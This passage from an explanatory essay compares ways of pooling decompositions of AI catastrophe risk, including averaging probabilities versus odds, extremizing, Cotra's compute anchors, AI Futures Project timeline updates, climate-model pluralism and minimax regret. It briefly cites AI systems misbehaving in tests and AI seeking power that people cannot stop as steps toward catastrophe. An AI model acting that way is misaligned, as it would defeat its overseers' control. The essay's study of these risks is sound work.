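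Bates considers averages misleading in cases like this and wants funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. That is sensible advice, since a single average hides the difference between a world where the risk is 73% and one where it is 0.1%. The same point is a weaker reason to call 1.6% the best estimate.

A second objection, raised by a commenter, was that the argument works best for Carlsmith's model, which is unusually conjunctive. The commenter mentioned Soares's case for a disjunctive structure. Bates replied that Soares had given a philosophical argument but no model that anyone could calculate with. Bates had searched two online forums and found only eleven usable models, ten of which were reviews that put new numbers into Carlsmith's.

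That was a fair description of the literature, but the result still depends just as much on Carlsmith's structure. If the three uncertain steps in the example are instead three independent routes to catastrophe, any one of which is enough, the same simulation gives the opposite result: seven of the eight worlds have a risk above 90%, and the eighth has a risk of 27%. Bates acknowledges that the findings hold only under specific structural assumptions, and planned to examine those separately. Like Hausfather's 841 versions of one simple climate model, the simulation covers parameter uncertainty but not structural uncertainty.

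## How can several decompositions yield one probability?

Suppose three decompositions put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, 30% and 80%, and someone who trusts them equally wants a single figure. The most common pooling rule gives 38%, and the main alternative gives 31%. The two rules make different assumptions about what the three numbers mean.

### Averaging the probabilities

The weighted average follows from the law of total probability if the decompositions are rival hypotheses and exactly one of them is right:

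P(catastrophe) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Here w₁ is the probability that the first hypothesis is right, and p₁ is the probability of catastrophe if it is. The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the result is (5 + 30 + 80)/3, or about 38%.

Averaging the probabilities is the right rule for some problems. If a patient is equally likely to have any of three diseases, which kill 5%, 30% and 80% of the people who catch them, the patient's risk of death is 38%.

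The highest estimate has the most influence on the average. The 80% estimate contributes 80 of the 115 points in the sum, or 70%, although it has only a third of the weight. If the other two estimates were zero, the average would still be 27%. That makes sense for the patient, because a one in three chance of having the deadliest disease really is that dangerous. It is more worrying if the 80% came from someone who listed ten vivid scenarios and was unwilling to give any of them less than 15%.

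Carlsmith's six steps and Soares's list of requirements could both describe the same world reasonably well, or both could leave out what actually happens, so decompositions of AI risk aren't quite like diseases. The weights can instead be read as someone's chances of settling on each decomposition's answer after thinking everything through. If they expect to settle on 5%, 30% or 80%, with equal chances of each, their probability today should be the average, 38%. If it were lower, they would already expect to raise it on average, so they should raise it now. They can also reserve some weight for settling on a different answer.

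### Averaging the odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A probability of 5% means odds of 0.053, 30% means 0.43, and 80% means 4. The geometric mean of these three odds is the cube root of their product, which is 0.45. Dividing 0.45 by 1.45 converts the odds back to a probability of 31%.

Multiplying odds makes sense because evidence multiplies odds too. Suppose researchers discover something that is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Everyone should then double their odds. The geometric mean also doubles, from 0.45 to 0.90 (a probability of 47%), whether people pool their estimates before or after hearing the news. With the plain average, the order matters. Updating the pooled 38% gives 55%, but updating the three estimates and then averaging them gives 48%. Statisticians call the geometric mean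 externally Bayesian because the order doesn't affect its result.

This argument against averaging probabilities is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the weights stay fixed. The discovery was more likely according to the 80% decomposition than the 5% one, so people who see it should shift weight towards the 80% one. If they do, the weighted average is 55% in either order.

In practice, the rules differ most when one of the estimates is extreme:

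| Three estimates | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 30%, 80% | 38% | 31% |
| 5%, 30%, 40% | 25% | 20% |
| 5%, 30%, 99% | 45% | 57% |
| 0.05%, 30%, 80% | 37% | 9% |

Cutting the lowest estimate from 5% to 0.05% barely moves the average but lowers the geometric mean from 31% to 9%. This sensitivity is useful if the person who said 0.05% knows something the others don't. The geometric mean is therefore a good way to combine estimates from people who have seen different evidence and have each weighed everything they know.

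Pooling odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 1, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out. Suppose the future holds either extinction, permanent disempowerment or survival. One forecaster gives these 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. Pooling the odds of each outcome separately gives 40%, 40% and 10%, which adds up to only 90%. The usual fix is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescale the results to add up to 1. But then survival gets 15%, although both forecasters gave it 10%. If they had merged the two bad outcomes before pooling, survival would have got 10%. The result depends on how finely the possibilities are divided, which is a serious drawback for pooling decompositions.

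On ordinary forecasting questions, the geometric mean of odds has done slightly better than the plain average. Across about 850 resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, it had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the plain average, with newer forecasts given more weight in both. That weighting made a larger difference, improving the plain average's score from 0.138 to 0.122.

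### Which rule suits decompositions?

Unlike the Metaculus forecasts, the output of a decomposition usually isn't anyone's overall judgment. Carlsmith, for example, treats his 5% as a lower bound. Averaging probabilities is easier to justify when each comes from a single line of argument and their assumptions conflict.

The average of Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% and Carlsmith's 5% is 2.5%, but the geometric mean of their odds is about 0.01%. With the geometric mean, one person's extreme confidence about two steps can nearly cancel the other's estimate. Someone deciding whether to spend money on safety would have to be very sure of Thorstad's reasoning before accepting a figure 250 times lower than the average.

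No rule that uses only the numbers can be right every time, so people who pool estimates need to know how the forecasters reached them. In an example from the philosopher Toby Ord, three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third player has a 50% chance of winning. Neither of them can have the king, because a player with the king would have said 0%. So the third player must have it, and the right answer is 100%, but every averaging rule gives 50%.

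The choice of weights can also matter more than the choice of rule. If someone gives the 5%, 30% and 80% decompositions weights of 60%, 30% and 10% instead of equal ones, the average falls from 38% to 20%, and the geometric mean falls from 31% to 13%.

### Pushing the result towards 0 or 1

Averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. One reason is that an error in the odds changes a probability less when it pushes the forecast towards 0% or 100% than when it pushes it equally far towards 50%. Suppose the evidence justifies odds of 19 to 1, or 95%. One forecaster's odds are 4.5 times too low and another's are 4.5 times too high, so they say 81% and 99%. The average of their probabilities is 90%, whereas the geometric mean of their odds gives the correct 95%. The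 other reason is that forecasters who know they lack some of the information stay closer to 50% than the group's combined knowledge would justify.

The standard correction is called extremizing. It usually means raising the pooled odds to some power d greater than 1:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)ᵈ

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a version of this on forecasts from over 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical questions. The extremized geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score of the methods compared. The ordinary geometric mean scored worse, but better than the plain average and the median.

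However, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that the power is a free choice, and researchers who pick the best one after seeing the answers will make the method look better than it is. A power of 1.5 would turn the pooled 31% into 23%, while 2.5 would turn it into 12%. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 hardly changed the Brier score and gave worse results on another common score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Metaculus forecasters were underconfident before 2020 but much less so afterwards, so a correction that suited the early years would have been too strong later.

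Pushing a forecast towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, can move it in the wrong direction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) notes that, strictly speaking, the forecast should be pushed away from the prior probability, which is what people would have estimated before seeing their evidence. In the earlier example, the event had a base rate of 10%, and two people had independent evidence that raised each of their estimates to 30%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should say 62%. Squaring the pooled odds would instead lower the forecast from 30% to 16%, because 30% is closer to 0 than to 1.

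There is no agreed prior for AI catastrophe. Someone whose prior is 1% could see a pooled estimate of 31% as a sign of strong evidence and raise it, while someone whose prior is 50% could lower it. The forecasters have also mostly read the same arguments, so there is less separate information to combine. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when forecasters should instead make the average less extreme. Overconfident forecasters who share most of their information are obvious candidates for this adjustment. If one person builds three decompositions, all three draw on the same person's knowledge, so the case for extremizing the result is very weak.

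### The chance that the argument is wrong

A decomposition gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that drops this assumption. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

They imagine a report that puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and gives the disaster only a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

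The chance that a scientific argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make errors in about 1 to 2% of the drug doses they give, even though lives depend on getting them right. Ord and colleagues recommend considering three ways an argument can fail. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply it badly, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation.

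If there is even a 1% chance that the reasoning behind Thorstad's 0.00002% estimate is badly flawed, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is, the formula gives a total risk of about 0.05%, which is 2,500 times as high.

Ord and colleagues say that the correction makes little difference to moderate probabilities, and might change 10% to 10.001%. But they have in mind arguments that are very unlikely to be flawed. A breakdown of AI risk could easily have a 40% chance of leaving out something important. If the risk is 20% in that case, an estimate of 5% rises to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%, or 11%, while an estimate of 80% falls to 56%.

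Adding another decomposition helps if it could fail for different reasons than the others. If two decompositions each have a 40% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is only 16%. If both would fail because of the same mistaken assumption about how AI training works, that chance is close to 40%.

### Less formal proposals

People can also combine arguments without choosing a rule in advance. In *Model combination and adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a method for questions with few similar past cases and poorly understood causes. He recommends starting with several comparison classes, combining them into a rough estimate, and then adjusting it for what is known about the particular case.

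For AI risk, someone might compare advanced AI with earlier technologies, which suggests a risk of 0.5%, and with the arrival of a more intelligent species, which suggests 20%. If they give the comparison with technologies 80% of the weight, the starting estimate is 4.4%. They might then raise it because AI systems have misbehaved in tests, or lower it because companies are working on the problem. An advantage of this method is that it uses both the comparisons and evidence about AI itself. But nothing limits the final adjustment, so someone who had already decided on 30% can adjust the estimate to match.

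Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related proposal in a 2014 essay, *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking*. Sequence thinking means making a best guess about each link in a chain of reasoning and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several perspectives and weighing their conclusions, while limiting how much any uncertain perspective can count. If a charity does a million times more good than the others according to one speculative calculation, a sequence thinker may give it everything, even after allowing for a 99% chance that the calculation is wrong. A cluster thinker treats the calculation as one point in the charity's favour. Karnofsky thinks sequence thinking is better for generating and explaining ideas, but trusts cluster thinking more for final decisions.

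This is advice about decisions. The closest simple rule for probabilities is probably the median. The median of 5%, 30% and 80% is 30%, even if the highest estimate rises to 99%. Limiting the influence of one estimate in this way protects people from a single bad argument, but it also makes them ignore a good one. For the patient with three possible diseases, the median would understate the danger.

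There is less evidence for averaging several approaches to one question than for averaging several people's forecasts. *Combining Forecasts*, a set of notes from a forecasting course, recommends averaging whenever there is more than one way to approach a question, but its own example gives mixed support. The question was whether an autobiography would stay in a top three, and averaging several comparison classes helped the writer reach a forecast of 36%. Another member of the course staff noticed that autobiographies often stay there for a while and that this one was unusually popular, and forecast well over 50%. The book did stay in the top three.

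Herzog and Hertwig's experiment with historical dates is closer to a real test, but participants changed their assumptions however they liked and did not have to break the question into new parts. A better test for AI risk would have people use several assigned decompositions to answer questions with known answers, then check whether the average of the resulting estimates beats both the best single decomposition and a direct guess.

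### Cotra's six anchors

Most attempts to combine models of AI have forecast when some kind of AI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be. The best known, a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimates when somebody will be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The answer depends on how much computation the training needs, and Cotra considered six "anchors" for this, mostly taken from biology:

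| Anchor for the computation needed | Weight |
|---|---|
| What a human brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Training a brain-sized neural network on tasks with quick feedback | 20% |
| The same, with slower feedback | 30% |
| The same, with very slow feedback | 15% |
| Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| What all the brains in our evolutionary history did | 10% |

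The remaining 10% was for the possibility that even the largest of these isn't enough. The anchors range from very roughly 10²⁴ operations for a growing brain to about 10⁴¹ for evolution. Cotra turned each anchor into a range of dates using forecasts of how quickly computers will get cheaper, algorithms improve and spending grow. The weighted average of the results had a median of about 2052.

Averaging the probabilities was reasonable because the anchors are competing guesses at a single quantity, the computation needed for training. But the six anchors differ only in that input. They share the same assumptions about prices, algorithms and spending, so averaging them can't correct errors in those assumptions. They also share the idea that enough computation is what matters, which goes back to earlier brain-based forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces this idea to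 Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg.

By 2022, Cotra had moved the median from 2052 to about 2040, partly because AI that could automate AI research seemed enough to transform the world. By late 2026, some forecasters expected such AI in 2027. Nothing has met Cotra's original definition yet, so 2052 could still be right, but few people who follow the field would now choose it.

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, compared a wider range of timeline models in 2023 and weighted them by how much they trusted each. This comes closer to combining models with different structures. The simplest form of one model, by Tom Davidson, leaves out computation and is based on how often ambitious research projects succeed after a given number of years of trying. Davidson's model gave about a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100, while Cotra's gave nearly 80% for transformative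 AI. An equal-weight average would be about 50%, but it would not be the probability of either milestone because the two are different.

### The model built on Carlsmith's steps

The MTAIR team's interactive model, built in the software Analytica, is a rare attempt to combine estimates of the risk itself. A user first decides how much to trust their own probabilities for Carlsmith's steps relative to the outside reviewers', which combines different inputs to a single structure. The user also scores broader considerations separately, such as whether AI is like a new species that could displace us, and then weighs them against Carlsmith's steps.

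A plain weighted average of the 5% from the steps and the 1% from the broader considerations would be 4% if the steps got three times the weight, and 3% with the equal weights that the workshop participants preferred.

The broader considerations do have a different structure, but a minimal one, since the user has to reduce each set of arguments to a number. Some of them also aren't estimates of the risk. For example, the poor record of past futurists is a reason to distrust Carlsmith's steps, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. Ord and colleagues' formula handles this better, because the futurists' record lowers the chance that the argument is sound, and the user then has to estimate separately how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument is unsound.

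The team considered adding a second full decomposition that lists what has to go right for humanity to survive. The published model doesn't include it, so it can't show the effect of pooling two detailed decompositions with opposite structures.

### Three methods that agreed

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, has gone furthest in using several models, though again for dates. Its main model originally predicted AI progress from METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. In the 2025 post, the group also used a much simpler method, extrapolating the revenue of the leading AI companies. That revenue was about $20 billion and multiplying by about 4.1 each year, a rate that would bring it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gave this extrapolation some weight in its overall views but kept it out of the main model.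 In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways to forecast the automated coder, one based on revenue and the other on uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers. In a simplified version of the uplift method, the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings,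 or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. The full model gives earlier dates because it also includes AI speeding up AI research.

Each author then weighted the three methods, giving the most weight to uplift, and the model averaged the resulting forecasts. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and he took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

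It was a fairly weak reason. Like Cotra's anchors, the three methods are mainly different ways of estimating how capable an AI has to be to count as an automated coder. They share the rest of the model, including its account of how quickly research improves AI. The same person also chose the inputs for all three, and the group admits that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. The results depended much more on the forecaster than on the method. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

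The other two authors allowed for the model being wrong. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by 2035 to 80%. Ord and colleagues' formula gives the same 60% if the model has a 75% chance of being sound and the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 is 30% when it isn't. Lifland had adjusted his forecasts to later dates than an earlier model gave for the same reason, and thought he had turned out to be right.

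### The November update

Less than three months later, the group decided that its forecasts had been too slow. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the August set, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, the August methods agreed with one another but shared an error.

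This time the group tried five simple models as well as its main one. They forecast when AI will be a "superhuman researcher", meaning that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
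| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending how much extra speed-up each gain in AI capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Main model, keeping only runs with the observed speed-up | February 2027 |

Unlike averaging, the last method combines a model with evidence. The main model produces many simulated futures, and the group kept only those in which AI's contribution to progress had reached the estimated level by November 2026. This is a sensible way to update, but it relies on futures that were very unlikely under the model, and the group suspects that some of the model's assumptions are wrong. When the group also required the futures to match an estimate for May 2026, the date moved later.

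The authors all now think a superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

These six methods differ more in structure than the three from August did. But several of them extrapolate from how much AI is speeding up work at one company, Anthropic, and the METR report influenced the overall forecasts most. If something other than AI is causing that speedup, many of the dates would move together. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that more computing power for experiments probably contributed. He also objects to the step from automating AI research to beating experts at everything. People who expect slower progress usually think this step needs data from outside AI research, which could take a long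 time to collect, and METR's findings have no bearing on that.

Neither update estimates the chance of a catastrophe. In Carlsmith's breakdown, their forecasts would mainly affect the first step, whether people can build such systems by 2070. Raising that step from 65% to 100% would raise the total from 5% to about 8% if the other steps stayed the same. They would stay the same because the model of AI progress doesn't cover whether the systems will seek power or whether anyone could stop them.

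## What use are several decompositions if they are not combined?

Every pooling rule needs weights, even if they are equal, and nobody has a good way to choose them for decompositions of AI risk. An alternative is to consult several decompositions without merging their results. Some philosophers, climate scientists and economists defend this practice for climate models.

Parker (2006), in *Understanding Pluralism in Climate Modeling*, explains why climate scientists used models that contradict one another. Some models do different jobs. A simple, fast model can estimate the global average temperature, while estimating regional changes requires a complex one. According to Parker, scientists also used many different complex models to study the same future warming because they could not tell which was best. At the time, the models disagreed even about whether changes in clouds would add to warming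 or offset some of it. Nobody could check projections decades ahead, and no model did best in every comparison with observations.

Climate scientists run all the plausible models and use the results together, even though the models' assumptions can't all be true. Parker calls this "pragmatic integrative pluralism". When two theories conflict, scientists usually look for evidence that eliminates one of them instead. Comparing the models' projections shows climate scientists how much their uncertainty about clouds and other processes matters for a particular question. They can't yet answer the question if the projections are far apart, but if the projections are close together, the uncertainty may not matter much, unless the models share an error.

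Even a poor model can help. *Competition and pluralism in climate modeling* (2022) points to research on "emergent constraints", in which scientists look across many models for a link between something they can observe today and future warming. They can find such a link only if the models differ, and models that turn out to be wrong can provide some of that variation.

### Storylines

An average can describe a future that no model predicts. If half the models predict that Europe's winter storms will shift far north and half predict that they will shift far south, the average shows little change. In *Storylines*, Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) suggest describing a few futures separately instead. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how an event or a longer change could unfold, with no probability assigned to it.

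One of their examples is a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. Heavy snow fell, and then a warm front and a stream of very moist air brought rain and melted the snow. Floods and mudflows blocked roads and a tunnel. Researchers can ask how similar weather would play out in a warmer climate, where the air would carry more moisture. Such events would probably become rarer in autumn and more common in winter. In winter, frozen ground would send more water straight into the rivers, but colder snow would need more heat to melt. Engineers can use this account to test flood defences without knowing how often such a flood will happen.

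The Dutch Delta Commission similarly divided sea-level rise into its components and worked out how each might plausibly develop if the world warmed greatly. When later research using a similar method produced higher figures, the Dutch commissioned a new study of what those figures would mean for the country's safety. The purpose of this decomposition is to plan defences rather than to estimate a probability.

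A 1995 report described which parts of New York's transport system a hurricane could flood. In 2009, a new subway station still opened without substantial flood protection, next to an old station that the report had identified as high-risk. The new station cost about $550 million, and Hurricane Sandy flooded it three years later. But the transit authority knew which tunnels would probably flood and removed signal equipment from them before the storm. Shepherd and colleagues think this may have allowed most of the subway to reopen within a week instead of a month.

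Kasirzadeh's account of catastrophe by accumulation could serve as a storyline for AI, since it describes how institutions might weaken but gives no probability that they will. A regulator could ask whether a plan for shutting down dangerous systems would still work if cyberattacks and disinformation had already damaged communications and public trust.

Shepherd and colleagues acknowledge that storylines can seem anecdotal and therefore unscientific. For AI, a bigger worry is that readers will guess the probabilities that storylines leave out. Storylines are useful partly because people underreact to dangers they have never experienced, and a vivid account makes a danger feel real. But it can also make people overestimate the danger, as Tetlock's experts did when they considered detailed scenarios for Canada.

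### Reporting the whole range

The economist Charles Manski wants researchers to treat each credible model as possibly right. The idea comes from partial identification, the study of cases where data and reasonable assumptions narrow a quantity to a range rather than a single value. Suppose 80% of people answer a survey and half of them say yes. Between 40% and 60% of the whole group would say yes, depending on the people who didn't answer. To get a single figure, a researcher has to assume something about those people, such as that they resemble the rest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) argues that researchers make such assumptions too readily.

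Ranges can sometimes be combined without weights. In one of Manski's examples, data from three doctors put patients' chance of survival at 40 to 70%, 20 to 60% and 50 to 100%. If the true chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must be between 50 and 60%, where the ranges overlap.

Carlsmith's and Soares's decompositions could work in a similar way. For anyone who accepts the numbers behind them, Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound and the 77.5% in Soares's illustration is an upper bound, because of what each decomposition leaves out. If both figures were about the same event, such a person could conclude that the risk is between 5% and 77.5% without deciding how to weight the two decompositions.

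That range is so wide that it may seem worthless. In 1954, the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues proposed an early version of the method as a cautious way to allow for missing survey answers, but Cochran later decided that it allowed for such large errors that it wasn't useful. Manski replies that researchers with a wide range should admit that they can't draw strong conclusions. Stronger assumptions would narrow the range but make it less credible.

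Whether a range is too wide also depends on the decision. If a safety measure is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 2%, a government that knows only that the risk is between 5% and 77.5% should adopt it. If the measure is worthwhile only above 20%, the government can't tell from the range whether to adopt it.

### Minimax regret

*Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, 2021) proposes a rule for decisions that the range does not settle. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski, 2026) describes that paper as arguing that scientists should stop combining the models in a multi-model ensemble into one forecast, as they usually do.

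The rule is called minimax regret. A policy's regret under a model is how much worse it does than the best available policy if that model is right:

regret = welfare under the best policy − welfare under the chosen policy

The decision maker finds each policy's largest regret across all the models, then chooses the policy for which this is smallest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units. A government can let AI development continue, or impose a delay that causes a loss of 10 units and halves the risk. Three decompositions give a risk without the delay of 5%, 30% and 80%.

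| Decomposition | Expected loss if development carries on | Expected loss with a delay | Regret of carrying on | Regret of delaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5% | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| B: 30% | 30 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| C: 80% | 80 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Largest regret | | | 30 | 7.5 |

The government should delay, because its largest regret would be 7.5 if it delays and 30 if it doesn't. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide how likely each decomposition is to be right. It also wouldn't change if ten more copies of A were added, although the equally weighted average risk would fall from 38% to 13%.

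Minimax regret can lead to a different choice from preparing for the worst. If the delay added 25 units of loss, the expected losses from delaying would be 27.5, 40 and 65. A government that looked only at the worst case would still delay, because its largest expected loss would be 65 if it delayed and 80 if it carried on. But the largest regret would now be 22.5 for delaying and 15 for carrying on, so a government using minimax regret would carry on.

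*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) applies the rule to six climate models and seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%. A discount rate is how much less a future cost counts for each year until it occurs. At 5%, a cost a century away counts for less than 1% of the same cost today, but at 1% it counts for more than a third. The paper compares 43 policies, which are doing nothing and the best policy for each of the 42 combinations of model and rate.

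They repeated this under nine sets of assumptions about the costs of warming and of cutting emissions. Each time, the rule led to a policy designed for a 2% discount rate and for one of the three models that project the most warming. In seven of the nine cases, the chosen policy would keep peak warming below 2°C even if the most sensitive model were right.

The low discount rates influence the result so much because mistakes cost far more under them. In one example, doing nothing costs 42% of the value of future world output at a 1% rate, compared with 3.5% for the best policy. At a 5% rate, the figures are 0.79% and 0.51%. The regret from doing nothing, which is the difference between the two costs, is therefore nearly 39 percentage points at the 1% rate and about 0.3 at the 5% rate.

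### What the choice depends on

Minimax regret does not require weights, but somebody still has to decide which models to include. If the government in the example left out decomposition C, the largest regret of carrying on would fall from 30 to 5, and the government would carry on instead of delaying. One extreme decomposition can therefore determine the policy, even if the arguments for it are weak.

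Dominitz and Manski (2026) address part of this problem in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. They see no reason to think that any of the six climate models in the earlier work is correct, and they consider a simple division into possible and impossible models too rigid. They suggest giving each model a degree of membership between 0 and 1 and multiplying its regrets by it. If C had a membership of 0.2 and the others had 1, C's regret of 30 would shrink to 6, which is less than the 7.5 for delaying, so the government would carry on. Unlike probabilities, the memberships don't have to add up to 1, but choosing them requires much the same judgment as choosing weights. Dominitz and Manski also allow for the possibility that none of the models is right, and ask the decision maker to set limits on how well or badly each policy could then turn out.

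The choice also depends on which options are listed. In the earlier example, the government rejected a delay costing 25 units in favour of carrying on. Suppose the list also includes a ban that costs 50 units and removes the risk completely. Under C, the ban would be the best policy, so the regret of carrying on rises from 15 to 30. The largest regret is still 22.5 for the delay and is 45 for the ban, so the government now chooses the delay. Anyone who writes the list can therefore influence the choice between two options by adding a third that isn't chosen.

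Another objection is that anyone who acts reveals how they weight the estimates anyway. In the original example, delaying has the lower expected loss whenever the risk is above 20%, so a government that delays acts as if it put the risk above 20%. With two policies like these, minimax regret always gives the same answer as using the average of the lowest and highest estimates, here 42.5%, and ignoring the rest.

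In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if they were maximising expected value, using some set of probabilities. Manski points out that these probabilities are only a mathematical description of the person's choices and need not match what they believe. Minimax regret also breaks Savage's axioms, as the example with the ban shows, so the theorem doesn't cover it. These points are a fair defence of minimax regret for a government that has no idea which decomposition is best. But it is hard to see why a government with good reasons to think C is less plausible than A should ignore them.

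### Ignorance and chance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that a single probability mixes up chance and ignorance. He imagines that you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one side in six definitely has a star, and as many as four might have one. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility. The gap between them comes from the three sides you haven't seen, and he thinks most of our uncertainty about AI catastrophe also comes from ignorance.

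He suggests asking experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen (C), how certain they are that it won't (N), and how much they don't know. The three numbers add up to 1, and the probability is C/(C + N). In one study, a group of sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%, which is 250 times as high. Lohn shows that the two groups could still agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe:

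| Group | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

This is only a mathematical possibility. The groups' arguments suggest that they did disagree about the evidence for catastrophe. But nobody asked them how much they thought they didn't know, which would be an easy question to add.

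Lohn admits that people may find these numbers as hard to estimate as probabilities. The rules for combining them also give very different results. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the remaining 85% and 80% to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they assign the remainder to no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule.

Such wide ranges are also hard to act on. The concerned group in the table has a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85%. Lohn warns that these aren't always bounds on the probability. If a government treated them as bounds anyway and used minimax regret in the two-policy example, it would act as if the risk were about 50%. It would do the same for any other danger about which people knew almost nothing.

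### Variety in alignment research

A government eventually has to choose a policy, but a research field can pursue several ideas at once. *Levels of Pluralism* (Shimi, 2022) distinguishes four levels at which alignment researchers might do this. One researcher can use many methods. A field can try several approaches to the same version of a problem, make the problem precise in several ways, or work on several problems. Shimi expects variety to help most with approaches and with ways of making the problem precise.

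One of his examples is the formula for water. Early 19th-century chemists knew that water contains 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, the formula is HO, and if it weighs 16 times as much, the formula is H₂O. Chemists could not tell which was right from the weights alone, and averaging the two formulas would not have helped. They therefore worked with several definitions of atoms at once, based on things like weights, gas volumes and which parts of a compound could replace one another. Each worked well for some substances, and by the 1860s chemists had reached agreement, largely by joining several of these definitions.

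This is a good example of why a field should not settle on one framework too early, but it doesn't show how often variety helps. Shimi notes that linguists successfully reconstructed features of ancient languages with essentially one method. He also sets aside the question of resources, which matters in practice. In *For a Pluralism of Climate Modeling Strategies*, Pacchetti, Jebeile and Thompson (2024) argue that climate science puts too much of its funding into ever more detailed models and should divide it more fairly among different strategies.

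Shimi is much more doubtful about working on several different problems, and had trouble finding a historical case where it helped. Some problems will be easier than others, and researchers will tend to choose those. He calls this "Avoiding The Hard Bit", a phrase from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Choosing easier problems is fine if the aim is to learn more in general, but not if a particular problem has to be solved. For example, a team that finds inner alignment too difficult might switch to making chatbots refuse dangerous requests. It could make progress there and still not know how to tell whether a much more capable system has the right goals.

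## Do the conditions for a useful ensemble hold in alignment?

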